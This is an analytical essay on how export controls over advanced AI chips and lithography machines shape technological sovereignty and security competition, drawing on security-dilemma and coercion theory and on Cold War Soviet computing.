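# Technological sovereignty and restricted access to advanced AI as a source of international security competition

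## The AI supply chain, export controls and what states mean by technological sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain, run and govern the technology it needs without another state being able to stop it. An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Export controls can limit other states' sovereignty in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because the strongest systems run on chips that only a few companies can make, and governments with jurisdiction over those companies can decide who buys them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018 and has widened the restrictions over time, according to a June 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Since 2023 China has controlled exports of critical minerals and the know-how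 to process them. Most other governments control neither the chips nor the minerals, and have to decide how much of an AI system they need to make at home.

### From chip design to trained model

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Much of the politics of AI is about hardware because training a leading model takes many thousands of AI chips running for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users requires additional chips.

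Engineers design chips with specialised software, mostly from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. An undated industry overview from MacroPolo counts this software as a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut others off. The leading AI chip firms, Nvidia, AMD and Google, are also American. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) puts the Ascend chips of China's Huawei about one generation behind theirs. Nvidia's position has weakened slightly. TrendForce estimates that its share of world demand for the memory used in AI chips will fall from 66% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, as Google and Amazon bring out more chips of their own (The Korea Times, *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung*, 2026). This gives foreign buyers more suppliers to choose from, but Google and Amazon are American too.

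Nvidia only designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, according to a London School of Economics account of the supply chain behind ChatGPT. TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those shares cover every sort of contract chip, including the basic ones that drive computer screens. Production is more concentrated in the newest generations, which the industry labels with smaller numbers of nanometres. According to MacroPolo, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, only TSMC and Samsung produce at scale at 5 nanometres or below, and SMIC is at 7 nanometres. Intel may now also produce at scale at 5 nanometres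 or below.

To print circuits that fine, a foundry needs a lithography machine, which uses light to project the pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML of the Netherlands has been the only commercial maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) since the late 2010s. They cost about $200 million each, the next generation costs twice that, and ASML has sold nearly all its output through 2027, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. Nikon, Canon and some Chinese firms make machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology.

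No EUV machine has gone to China since the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence in 2019, but ASML may still sell many of its deep ultraviolet models there. Chinese factories can use these to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and more expensive. A Washington think tank estimates that Chinese factories had 343 of the better deep ultraviolet machines by early 2026, according to *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. In October 2026 a Chinese company showed a prototype EUV light source and claimed that 90% of it was domestically sourced. The light source is one component of a very complicated machine, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, considers China still far behind ASML.

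The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it working. Three companies make this memory. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) estimates that SK hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the estimates total 101%). The Chinese company closest to joining them is CXMT. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts its third-quarter share of the much larger market for ordinary working memory at 9%. Packaging firms then join memory and processor into one unit. MacroPolo rates China stronger in packaging than in fabrication, with about a quarter of the packaging and testing market.

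Data centres are the next link in the chain, and the published figures for them are older. García-Herrero and Dutta cite 2025 data that place about 75% of the measured performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and about 14% in China. China has the advantage in electricity, with about 3,200 gigawatts of installed generating capacity against about 1,300 in the United States. In 2024, American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced 40 notable models, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek produced 15, and Europe produced three, though the Chinese models came close to the American ones on benchmark tests. Unlike the earlier links in the chain, a model is a file, so its developer can keep it and sell access over the internet, or publish the parameters as an open-weight model that anyone with enough chips can run.

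This outline leaves out most of the chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide it into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to networking equipment, and find American and Chinese firms in most or all of the layers. They also distinguish between where a firm has its headquarters and where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one; Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. They caution that neither headquarters nor local operations prove that a government has any control. China's own chokepoint is far upstream, in refining metals that the electronics industry needs. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, it refines about 99% of the world's gallium and 83% of its germanium.

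### How an export control works

American export controls matter most because almost every stage of the supply chain uses American designs, software and tools. The Commerce Department administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by technical thresholds. For AI chips the main threshold is total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its operations. The exporter then uses the list entry and the country of destination to work out whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies, naming the end user and the intended use, and officials from Commerce and other departments approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. Some rules carry a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials will normally refuse. Even if the exporter applied honestly,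 diversion can occur later, when the goods move on to a user or country that had no licence to have them.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and sellers need a licence to send them even items that others in the same country could import freely.

The foreign direct product rule extends licensing beyond goods that leave the United States to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. For example, a Chinese company might design a chip and order it from a foundry in Taiwan that uses American equipment. If the chip or the customer falls within the rule, the foundry must get an American licence before it delivers, even though the chip never enters the United States. A companion rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. ASML's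 machines contain American parts too, and Segye Ilbo reports that a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, could use that connection to stop deep ultraviolet sales that Dutch law still allows. Such rules give Washington great reach, but they also give every foreign manufacturer a reason for designing out, which means replacing American parts so that the rules no longer apply.

American export controls apply to knowledge shared inside the United States. If a laboratory in California shows controlled chip technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the laboratory needs a licence first. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Remote access, the renting of computing power in another country's data centre, fits awkwardly into export controls because the customer gets the use of the chips without anyone shipping them to the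 customer.

SIPRI distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. Controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, whereas a sanction singles out one state or user in order to change its behaviour. By that test the American chip rules are a hybrid, since they use the machinery of export control against named countries. The traditional kind rests on four control regimes, informal groups of supplier states that agree by consensus on what to control and leave each member to write the result into its own law:

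- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology.
- The Australia Group (1985) covers goods that could help to make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the related technology.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Semiconductors come up here.

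China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to the other three in the 2000s, but the applications stalled because members worried about its proliferation record.

### Building the technology or governing it

Officials who call for technological sovereignty do not all want the same thing. García-Herrero and Dutta sort the academic literature into two traditions that rarely engage with each other. One, which they call hard sovereignty, means self-sufficiency, so a state is more sovereign the more of the supply chain it owns and could rebuild by itself. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) similarly distinguishes "strong" AI sovereignty, where every input is domestic, from a "weak" form that leaves some inputs to trusted allies. García-Herrero and Dutta hold that only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can approach hard sovereignty, and that every other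 state depends on one or both. Even the United States does not fully meet this standard, because Taiwan makes its best chips using Dutch machines. Washington has legal power over these foreign suppliers, which does not give it the capacity to produce the chips and machines domestically.

Soft sovereignty is control over how AI behaves and what happens to data, whoever built the system. A government exercises it through law, technical standards and the threat of closing its market. The European Union is the usual example, because global firms often find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to maintain separate products. Its weakness is that a regulator can fine or exclude a foreign supplier but cannot make it stay if the supplier's own government orders it to leave.

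García-Herrero and Dutta's proposal, "programmable sovereignty", adds to soft sovereignty a deliberately small amount of hardware, above all computing power that several states buy and run together. They compare it to a spare wheel. The coalition keeps using American or Chinese systems, but if one supplier cuts it off, it can move its critical work to its own machines and negotiate. They say this would make dependence reversible but would not end it. To show why a coalition is necessary, they grade seven economies on eleven layers of production and seven levers of governance. The EU leads on five of the seven levers but gets one of the two lowest of four grades on nine of the eleven layers. Taiwan leads the world in fabrication but gets the lowest grade on every lever. The grades are García-Herrero and Dutta's own qualitative judgments, but the pattern is clear enough to hold even if some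 of them are disputed.

García-Herrero and Dutta say that neither Washington nor Beijing, acting alone, could easily deny the coalition its fallback, partly because Taiwan and South Korea would bring fabrication and memory. This seems too hopeful. Taiwanese foundries use American tools, so the foreign direct product rule gives Washington a way to block the coalition's supply of new chips. The coalition could keep running the machines it already had, perhaps for a few years before they fell badly behind. García-Herrero and Dutta also do not say what would stop a member from keeping its computing power to itself once it had enough.

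### From denial to weaker controls: the claim in four links

These definitions matter to the common argument that technology denial is self-defeating. A state becomes a new supplier of chips only if it achieves self-sufficiency, while one that settles for good regulation and a backup remains a customer. The argument has four steps, and each could fail separately.

1. Denial prompts self-sufficiency. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese work on competing machines, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, from a Chinese state newspaper. Segye Ilbo quotes his chief executive to similar effect: Chinese customers have little motive to develop substitutes while they can still buy from ASML. Both men have machines to sell. The link would look weak if China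 had been spending as heavily before the refusals, if industries that nobody cut off had moved just as fast, or if the states under denial mostly rented and smuggled instead of building.

2. Self-sufficiency changes who has the capability. Spending need not produce usable chips. The three largest Chinese foundries together had 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022, despite a large expansion of older production lines, as the Taiwanese news site reports in UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. That is awkward for the claim but far from fatal, since the AI boom has swollen TSMC's revenue and with it the total, while SMIC's own revenue grew by 20% in that one quarter. Better evidence against the link would be a count of AI chips that stayed small after years of effort, or proof that states got their capability from foreign open-weight models and rented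 chips.

3. The change sharpens military rivalry. Frazier argues that the pursuit of strong sovereignty raises the odds of an arms race, because governments that treat AI as a security asset steer it towards military uses and each then sees its fears confirmed in the others. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. He offers a mechanism and some examples, not a test. Armed forces might field AI perfectly well on older or commercially bought chips, in which case the supply of advanced ones would matter little to them. The rivalry might follow older quarrels such as the one over Taiwan. It is even possible that a state which nobody can cut off feels safer and behaves more calmly.

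4. New suppliers erode the controls. A control loses its effect where there is foreign availability, a comparable product from a supplier outside it. For this link to hold, the new producers must have chips to spare for export, and the chips must be good enough that buyers accept them in place of American ones. It would fail if the controls were weakening for other reasons, and SIPRI's account of the four regimes points that way: it blames Russian vetoes and the unilateral use of controls by Washington and Beijing, and does not mention new suppliers as a cause.

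## Theory: when denial slows a rival and when it provokes one

The claim that denial defeats itself applies the security dilemma to technology. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave that dilemma its standard form. The argument has three premises:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them or to enforce their promises.
2. No state can be sure what another intends, or what a later government there will intend.
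3. Much of what a state acquires for its own protection would also help it to attack.

When one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours become less safe and arm in turn. Both sides can end up poorer and less secure even if neither wanted a fight.

Jervis compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Restraint becomes more likely when a state would lose little if its rival cheated, when it would gain little by cheating itself, when an arms race would be very costly, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

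Two variables make the dilemma better or worse. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Where defence has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbour only slightly less so. The second is whether offensive and defensive forces look different. If they do, a state that wants only safety can show that it is peaceful by buying defensive forces. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the forces look alike, because a peaceful state then has good reason to strike early and no way to prove that it won't.

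AI probably sits towards the dangerous end, though the evidence on the offence-defence balance is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report analysts' view that AI may favour cyber attackers until defenders use it on a similar scale, but add that the attacks seen so far exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. It is also hard to tell peaceful from hostile preparations, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it serves a bank or an air force.

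### When civilian technology looks military

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, develops a theory of "dual-use distinguishability", or how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. Earlier writers thought this depended mainly on the technology. Kot argues that it also depends on how far the government of the country holding the technology can direct private firms, and how far that country's civilian and military industries share technology, factories and staff.

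Kot starts from the premises that a state will plan for the worst if it cannot tell what a rival will do with an important technology, and that close ties between the rival's firms, government and armed forces make this harder to tell. Kot concludes that as those ties deepen, other states will increasingly treat the rival's civilian technology as military and restrict more of it.

An official screening a foreign company can check who owns it and how often it has supplied its country's armed forces. This works while suspicious buyers are exceptions. But if a blacklisted company can reappear under a new name, or its government can pressure any firm it likes, the official learns little from these records. The exporting government might then give up on screening buyers one at a time and restrict the whole country, which is simpler. Kot argues that American policy towards China took this path.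 From the 1990s Washington approved exports for civilian buyers and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese armed forces. It later moved to country-wide limits, as Xi Jinping's government tied civilian industry more closely to national security.

Kot also points out that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips has troubled Washington much less than China's technological rise. The comparison is weak because Taiwan is a partner and China a rival, so Washington would probably treat them differently even if their firms had identical ties to the state. Kot acknowledges that one case cannot show that the theory holds elsewhere. Domestic politics offers a competing explanation. Hugo Meijer's history of American technology trade with China, which Kot reviews, describes a struggle among officials who want tight controls, others who favour trade, and a "Run Faster" camp. On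 that account, controls could tighten because one group won an argument in Washington, regardless of what China was doing.

A state cannot stop a neighbour from building tanks, so it builds its own or finds allies. But a technological rival may be buying its capability from the state's own companies, and the state can block those sales. Kot notes that scholars disagree about whether doing so is defensive or offensive. American officials described the chip controls of October 2022 as a way to keep dangerous goods from China's military, while outside analysts described them as an attempt to stop China becoming an advanced economy. If Beijing sees the controls as the analysts did, they can set off the spiral just as an arms purchase would.

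### Chokepoints and the reason to leave

Refusal hurts only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why buyers often can't. Their premises are that networks of finance, information and supply tend to grow around a few hubs, that each hub falls under the legal authority of some state, and that some of those states have the laws and agencies to make a hub obey. Such a state can use the hub to watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or order the hub to shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

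They examined two networks to see whether the argument was plausible. The United States and its allies together have authority over the messaging system banks use to arrange payments, so they can watch other countries and exclude them if they agree to do so. Washington has authority over the main internet companies without needing its allies, which lets it watch other countries there too, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand another country's exclusion.

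Advanced chips resemble the payment system more than the internet. American export law supplies the power to exclude, but that power works better when the Dutch and Taiwanese governments cooperate. AI models that customers use over the internet also offer the panopticon effect. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent for espionage against about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state sponsor. Anthropic could detect the group because it was using Anthropic's service, and would have seen nothing if the group had run an open-weight model on its own chips. So a state that uses its chokepoint may drive away the users it could watch.

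Farrell and Newman end with the clash between states that exploit networks and states that try to counter them, and their argument implies that coercion encourages states to leave. They think that imbalances in networks last, whereas the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected them to even out as more hubs appeared. If Farrell and Newman are right, leaving is expensive and states need a strong reason to do it. Being coerced, or seeing another state coerced, could give them that reason.

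### A model of coercion and fragmentation

How strong the reason must be depends on what the country would lose. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that a country's dependence turns on how well it could find substitutes, as buyer and as seller, if someone cut the trade. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, build a formal model in which governments can see a cut-off coming and prepare for it. One country, the hegemon, controls an input that firms everywhere else want. Events run in a fixed order:

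1. Every government sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. It can subsidise a home-made alternative or discourage use of the hegemon's product, and it cannot change its mind later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm must pay or make some other concession, or lose access to the inputs that the hegemon controls.
3. Firms accept or refuse, and then produce.

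Let A be what a firm earns with access, O what it earns without access, and T the cost of the hegemon's demands. The firm accepts only if A − T is at least as large as O, so the most the hegemon can take is A − O. In the model it takes all of this and leaves the firm with O. The firm's government therefore can't help its own country by making access more valuable, because the hegemon collects the gain. It can help only by raising O, which a better domestic alternative would do. The hegemon wants O to stay low, so it will press foreign firms to use less of the alternative to keep it small and low in quality.

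In the simplest version of the model, every government bans the hegemon's product outright and subsidises its own, leaving the hegemon with no power. Clayton and colleagues regard this result as extreme. In their general version, governments move towards these policies without adopting them in full, and where one firm's choices don't affect prices or other firms' productivity, the best policy is not to intervene.

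The harm to others comes from economies of scale. The model's main example is a payment system, which becomes more useful as more people join it. When one country leaves, the system gets slightly worse for those who stay, so they have less to lose by leaving and some of them go too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Each government counts the security it gains and ignores the loss it causes elsewhere. In the simple version of the model, they all end up worse off than they would have been without coercion or protection against it. Chips plausibly work similarly, since a chip design costs so much that each lost customer raises the price for the rest, and programmers prefer to write for widely owned chips.

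Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, describes the same kind of harm in existing AI policy. Computing subsidies that exclude foreign firms, local-content rules and chip controls can benefit one country at the expense of others and reduce trust among them. She also writes that most countries have not adopted such policies, which is far from the complete break-up in the simple model. Cost may be the reason, because the countries that have adopted them tend to be rich and already have strong AI industries.

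In the model, the hegemon can also gain by limiting what it takes. If governments expect it to take everything, they keep their firms away and it gets nothing. If it can credibly promise to take only a small fixed share of A, firms do better by trading with it than by staying away, their governments let them trade, and the hegemon earns a little from a lot of trade. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as a way to make this kind of promise. Such a promise is hard to make credible under export control law, which is built on the government's right to stop exports whenever it sees a security risk.

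A country can also lose leverage faster than it loses market share. Clayton and colleagues find that controlling 95 per cent of an input gives much more leverage than controlling 85 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere is enough for a medium-sized country to withstand pressure. By that logic, a Chinese chip industry with modest exports could weaken American leverage over third countries well before it matched Nvidia.

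The model fits the American treatment of China less well. Its hegemon wants money and obedience, so it prefers to keep selling, whereas Washington refuses to sell. Clayton and colleagues do allow for a hegemon that wants to shrink a foreign activity it finds threatening, such as military research. But pursuing that aim weakens the hegemon's leverage, because a country that has already lost access has nothing more to lose by refusing the next demand. The model also has only one hegemon, while China has chokepoints of its own.

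### A worked example

In an invented example, a country relies on foreign chips, and a cut-off would cost it 200. A domestic substitute that removed the whole loss would cost 40. If the government puts the probability of a cut-off at p, doing nothing has an expected cost of 200p. Building the substitute therefore pays when 200p exceeds 40, or when p is above 20 per cent.

Now suppose the government does not know whether its supplier is restrained or ruthless. A restrained supplier would cut it off with a probability of 5 per cent, and a ruthless one with a probability of 50 per cent. The government thinks there are eight chances in nine that the supplier is restrained. The overall risk of being cut off is then (8 × 5 + 1 × 50) ÷ 9, or 10 per cent, so the government keeps buying.

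Then the supplier cuts off somebody else. A ruthless supplier is ten times as likely to do this as a restrained one, so the chance that the supplier is ruthless rises from one in nine to five in nine. This single act of denial triples the estimated risk of another cut-off to (4 × 5 + 5 × 50) ÷ 9, or 30 per cent, which is past the threshold.

No government does this calculation, but Woodward and Rogoyski describe a similar change. An American licensing order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and in their view this turned a theoretical risk of dependence into a demonstrated one. Allies lost access too, which mattered because an ally learns much less when a supplier refuses only the states it openly regards as military rivals.

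Building everything at home is not the only protection. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models and shared regional computing power. Suppose that a partial hedge costs 15 and halves the loss. The expected costs are then:

| Perceived risk of a cut-off | Do nothing | Partial hedge | Full substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 25 | 40 |
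| 20% | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| 30% | 60 | 45 | 40 |

The partial hedge is the cheapest choice between 15 and 25 per cent, and the full substitute is cheapest only above 25 per cent. A moderate scare could therefore produce a good deal of hedging but no new chip makers, which qualifies the claim that denial prompts self-sufficiency.

The cost of the substitute can also change. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by between two and three and a half times a year. If the substitute in the example cost 80, the risk would have to exceed 40 per cent before building it was better than doing nothing. A supplier that keeps improving its product can therefore refuse access more often without making a substitute worth building.

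*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) offers a way to value the threat itself. In its model of a trade crisis, two governments bargain, and the coercer wins a concession equal to half the difference between the two sides' losses. If the cut-off also costs the supplier 60 in lost sales, the supplier could extract (200 − 60) ÷ 2, or 70, from an unprotected customer. The partial hedge reduces that to 20. With the full substitute, the figure is −30, which means the supplier would give way. The losses in the model are political pressures on leaders, and they depend partly on how much hardship the public will accept before it complains, so a patient public can weaken a threat even if no new factories are built.

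Reassurance afterwards does not undo this. The supplier may behave so well that the perceived risk falls back to 10 per cent, but the country has already spent the 40 and has the substitute. It would abandon the substitute only if running it cost too much.

### The case for denial

In the worked example, losing the customer is a loss for the supplier. A government that fears the customer's armed forces may accept that loss, and there are several independent arguments for doing so.

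One argument for denial is that it can give a country a decisive lead. This requires that advanced AI gives a large military advantage, that the rival cannot get it without chips it is unable to make, and that the rival would need years to learn to make them. Whether the rival eventually catches up matters less than whether the leader gains something lasting in those years. It might, if AI speeds up research, including research on AI, because an early lead could then grow. Clayton and colleagues' model supports this argument because it assumes that a country has to build its substitute before the cut-off and cannot do it afterwards, at least in the medium run. So a sudden denial against an unprepared rival should do the most damage. Controls that tighten in stages are a poor compromise, because they warn the rival while it can still buy the goods.

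In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes that leads in AI last. Abiri opposes scrapping safety rules to win a race, but that policy, like denial, assumes that a lead will last. Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and a more recent test found a wide gap in one field. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not see quite that gap. Still, a lead that looks trivial on general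 benchmarks can be large in a field that armed forces care about. These results do not show that chip controls caused the gap or how long it will last.

Kot cites Jeffrey Ding's research on general-purpose technologies, which have uses across an economy. Ding argues that spreading such a technology widely adds more to a country's power in the long run than having the most advanced version. If he is right, denying a rival the best chips achieves less than it seems to, unless the shortage also slows everyday use.

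Another argument for denial is that the rival would seek self-sufficiency no matter what others sold it. Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, hold that without a higher authority to protect them, states survive most surely by gathering as much power as possible. Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim apply similar reasoning to technology in a 2018 paper that Kot discusses. They argue that a rising power has to innovate to keep growing, and that the dominant power is then likely to cut off its supply of technology. In the invented example, suppose the rival expects its own chip industry to bring 50 in growth and military strength. It will spend the 40 even if it sees no risk of a cut-off. Denial then doesn't provoke the spending, and continued sales would only help the rival in the meantime.

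Kot objects that this leaves out how states react to each other, and it seems unlikely that Chinese planners ignored what Washington was doing. A more practical objection is that a ministry's ambition does not give a new chip maker any customers. Clayton and colleagues point out that a hegemon can gain by keeping its exports cheap, because cheap imports discourage other countries from making their own. By that reasoning, selling China good foreign chips takes buyers away from Chinese ones. ASML's executives make the same argument about their lithography machines. But the Chinese government could order its firms to buy at home, so the argument depends largely on whether Beijing would let those firms choose, and whether it would have done so before the controls began.

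The remaining argument is that sales speed up the rival's military development. If civilian and military industry share technology, and the seller cannot check how its goods are used, some part of every civilian sale helps the armed forces. Kot quotes the Commerce Department, which justified its 2022 controls by saying that the Chinese military had used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Armed forces also want AI to combine data from many sensors and recommend targets. But a chip has little military use on its own, and Kot insists that anyone who calls it a threat should explain, step by step, how it becomes one. If the armed forces need few chips, denial will mostly hurt civilian firms.

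Much of the disagreement is about what the rival wants. If China mainly wants to be safe, refusing it chips gives it one more reason to be afraid. If it mainly wants to displace the United States, selling it chips is a mistake. Washington cannot observe which aim is stronger, and China may want both.

### What the evidence could check

Each argument leads to expectations that could turn out to be wrong:

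| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | A rival's efforts increase after a denial and ease after credible reassurance, if it has not yet built a substitute | Its efforts grow at the same rate whatever the supplier does |
| Dual-use distinguishability | Restrictions widen as a country's firms move closer to its government and armed forces | Restrictions follow the rival's capability, or politics at home, while those ties stay the same |
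| Weaponised interdependence | Denial works where one state, or a group of allies that agree, has legal authority over the hub, and its targets look for suppliers outside that authority | Denial works as well without the allies, or its targets do not look elsewhere |
| Coercion and fragmentation | Countries that nobody has cut off hedge too, and binding promises slow them down | Only direct targets hedge, and promises make no difference |
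| Decisive lead | The rival stays short of usable computing power for years, and this holds back its most capable systems | It catches up within months, or builds equally capable systems with fewer chips |
| Ambition regardless of denial | The rival spends heavily before any denial, including on products that nobody threatens to withhold | Spending begins after each refusal and goes to the refused products |
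| Sales speed up the military | Armed forces use imported chips and lose time without them | Armed forces manage with older, home-made or smuggled chips |

Chinese spending is the easiest evidence to find but the hardest to interpret, because either fear or ambition could explain it. A jump in spending after a denial fits the security dilemma, but an ambitious state that had been relying on imports would also have to spend more. Heavy spending before the denial looks like ambition, yet Clayton and colleagues expect frightened governments to prepare in advance. Two comparisons partly solve this problem. The first is between Chinese spending on products that Washington had just refused and spending on others that China also lacked. The second is between countries. Many states that rely on American AI have no prospect of displacing the United States, so if they too began to build or hedge after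 watching a denial, ambition would be a poor explanation.

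## Historical cases: what states did when they were refused technology

Since the start of the Cold War, governments have refused computers, rocket engines and satellite parts to states they distrusted. Some of those states built a substitute, others bought or stole what they wanted elsewhere, and a few gave up. In each case, it is useful to know what the supplier refused, what the other state did next, how long a substitute took, how good it was, and what happened to the supplier's control. Dates matter too, because a refusal cannot have caused a programme that was already under way.

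### Computers for the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 and closed in 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal organisation, and its members could approve exceptions to the embargo. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) lists fifteen members: the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve European allies. The members never cut off computer sales completely. *Time* reported that the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac machines in 1975 for about $5 million each.

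In 1951 Soviet engineers completed the first stored-program computer in continental Europe, two years after the British built theirs. By the mid-1960s they were far behind, and Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, attributes much of the lag to Soviet choices. The leadership wanted an independent industry, saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, and stopped its specialists from travelling to meet foreign colleagues. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them.

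In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their software. The Soviet Union's attempt at such a family was hard to program, and its factories probably built no more than 1,000 machines, whereas IBM had built over 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet government announced a replacement called Ryad in 1967, brought in its East European allies, and settled on IBM's design, partly because a vast amount of IBM software already existed. Six of the seven models were on show in Moscow by May 1973, nine years after IBM's announcement, but the largest did not enter production until 1977.

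The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers varied in quality. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), one East German model could run an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a small Soviet model. The CIA estimated that Ryad was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s and predicted that the gap would grow, so that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using the equivalent of Western models from the early 1970s. Copying had saved design work and reduced risk, but it committed the bloc to following IBM.

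The CIA's later assessment, *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory, four to six years in microprocessors and over ten years in magnetic storage. These figures compare when each side first delivered a product, and the CIA thought that counting quality and volume would add several more years. Factories in the non-communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between 100 and 1,000 times smaller. Low output made it harder to catch up, because chip makers learn which steps cause defects by making chips in very large numbers.

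It is harder to say how much of this the embargo caused. An opinion article in Asia Times (2022) argues that Western controls in the 1980s led to a lasting failure in Russian microelectronics, and notes that Russian weapons destroyed in Ukraine were full of American, European and Asian chips. But in 1985 the CIA attributed the computer lag mostly to the Soviet system. It said that managers chased production quotas at the expense of quality and gained little by taking risks, and that secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done.

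A factory in Yerevan shows that access to foreign technology could achieve little by itself. A Japanese company built the Soviet Union a complete plant for a type of computer memory and handed it over in 1976, the year the company stopped making that memory. The CIA gives the plant's capacity as 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality. Computers that did work were often badly used. Goodman found that a repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, military plants and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

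The embargo probably lengthened the lag. The CIA expected Soviet progress to depend heavily on acquiring Western and Japanese products, legally or not, and thought that complete factories or detailed production knowledge could close particular gaps for a while. Western Europe is a rough comparison. Its companies could buy and license American technology freely, but Goodman reports that most still had trouble competing with American firms in their home markets. The same access would probably have given the Soviet Union better computers without necessarily improving its computer industry.

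It is also unclear whether the embargo made Moscow spend more on computers. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis, argues that changes in Western controls during the 1960s changed Soviet policy. Goodman gives more weight to slowing economic growth and to the military's realisation that its isolated computer industry could not keep up. In any case, the Soviet Union was most self-sufficient in computing when it cared least about the field, and it relied more on foreign technology once it began to take computers seriously.

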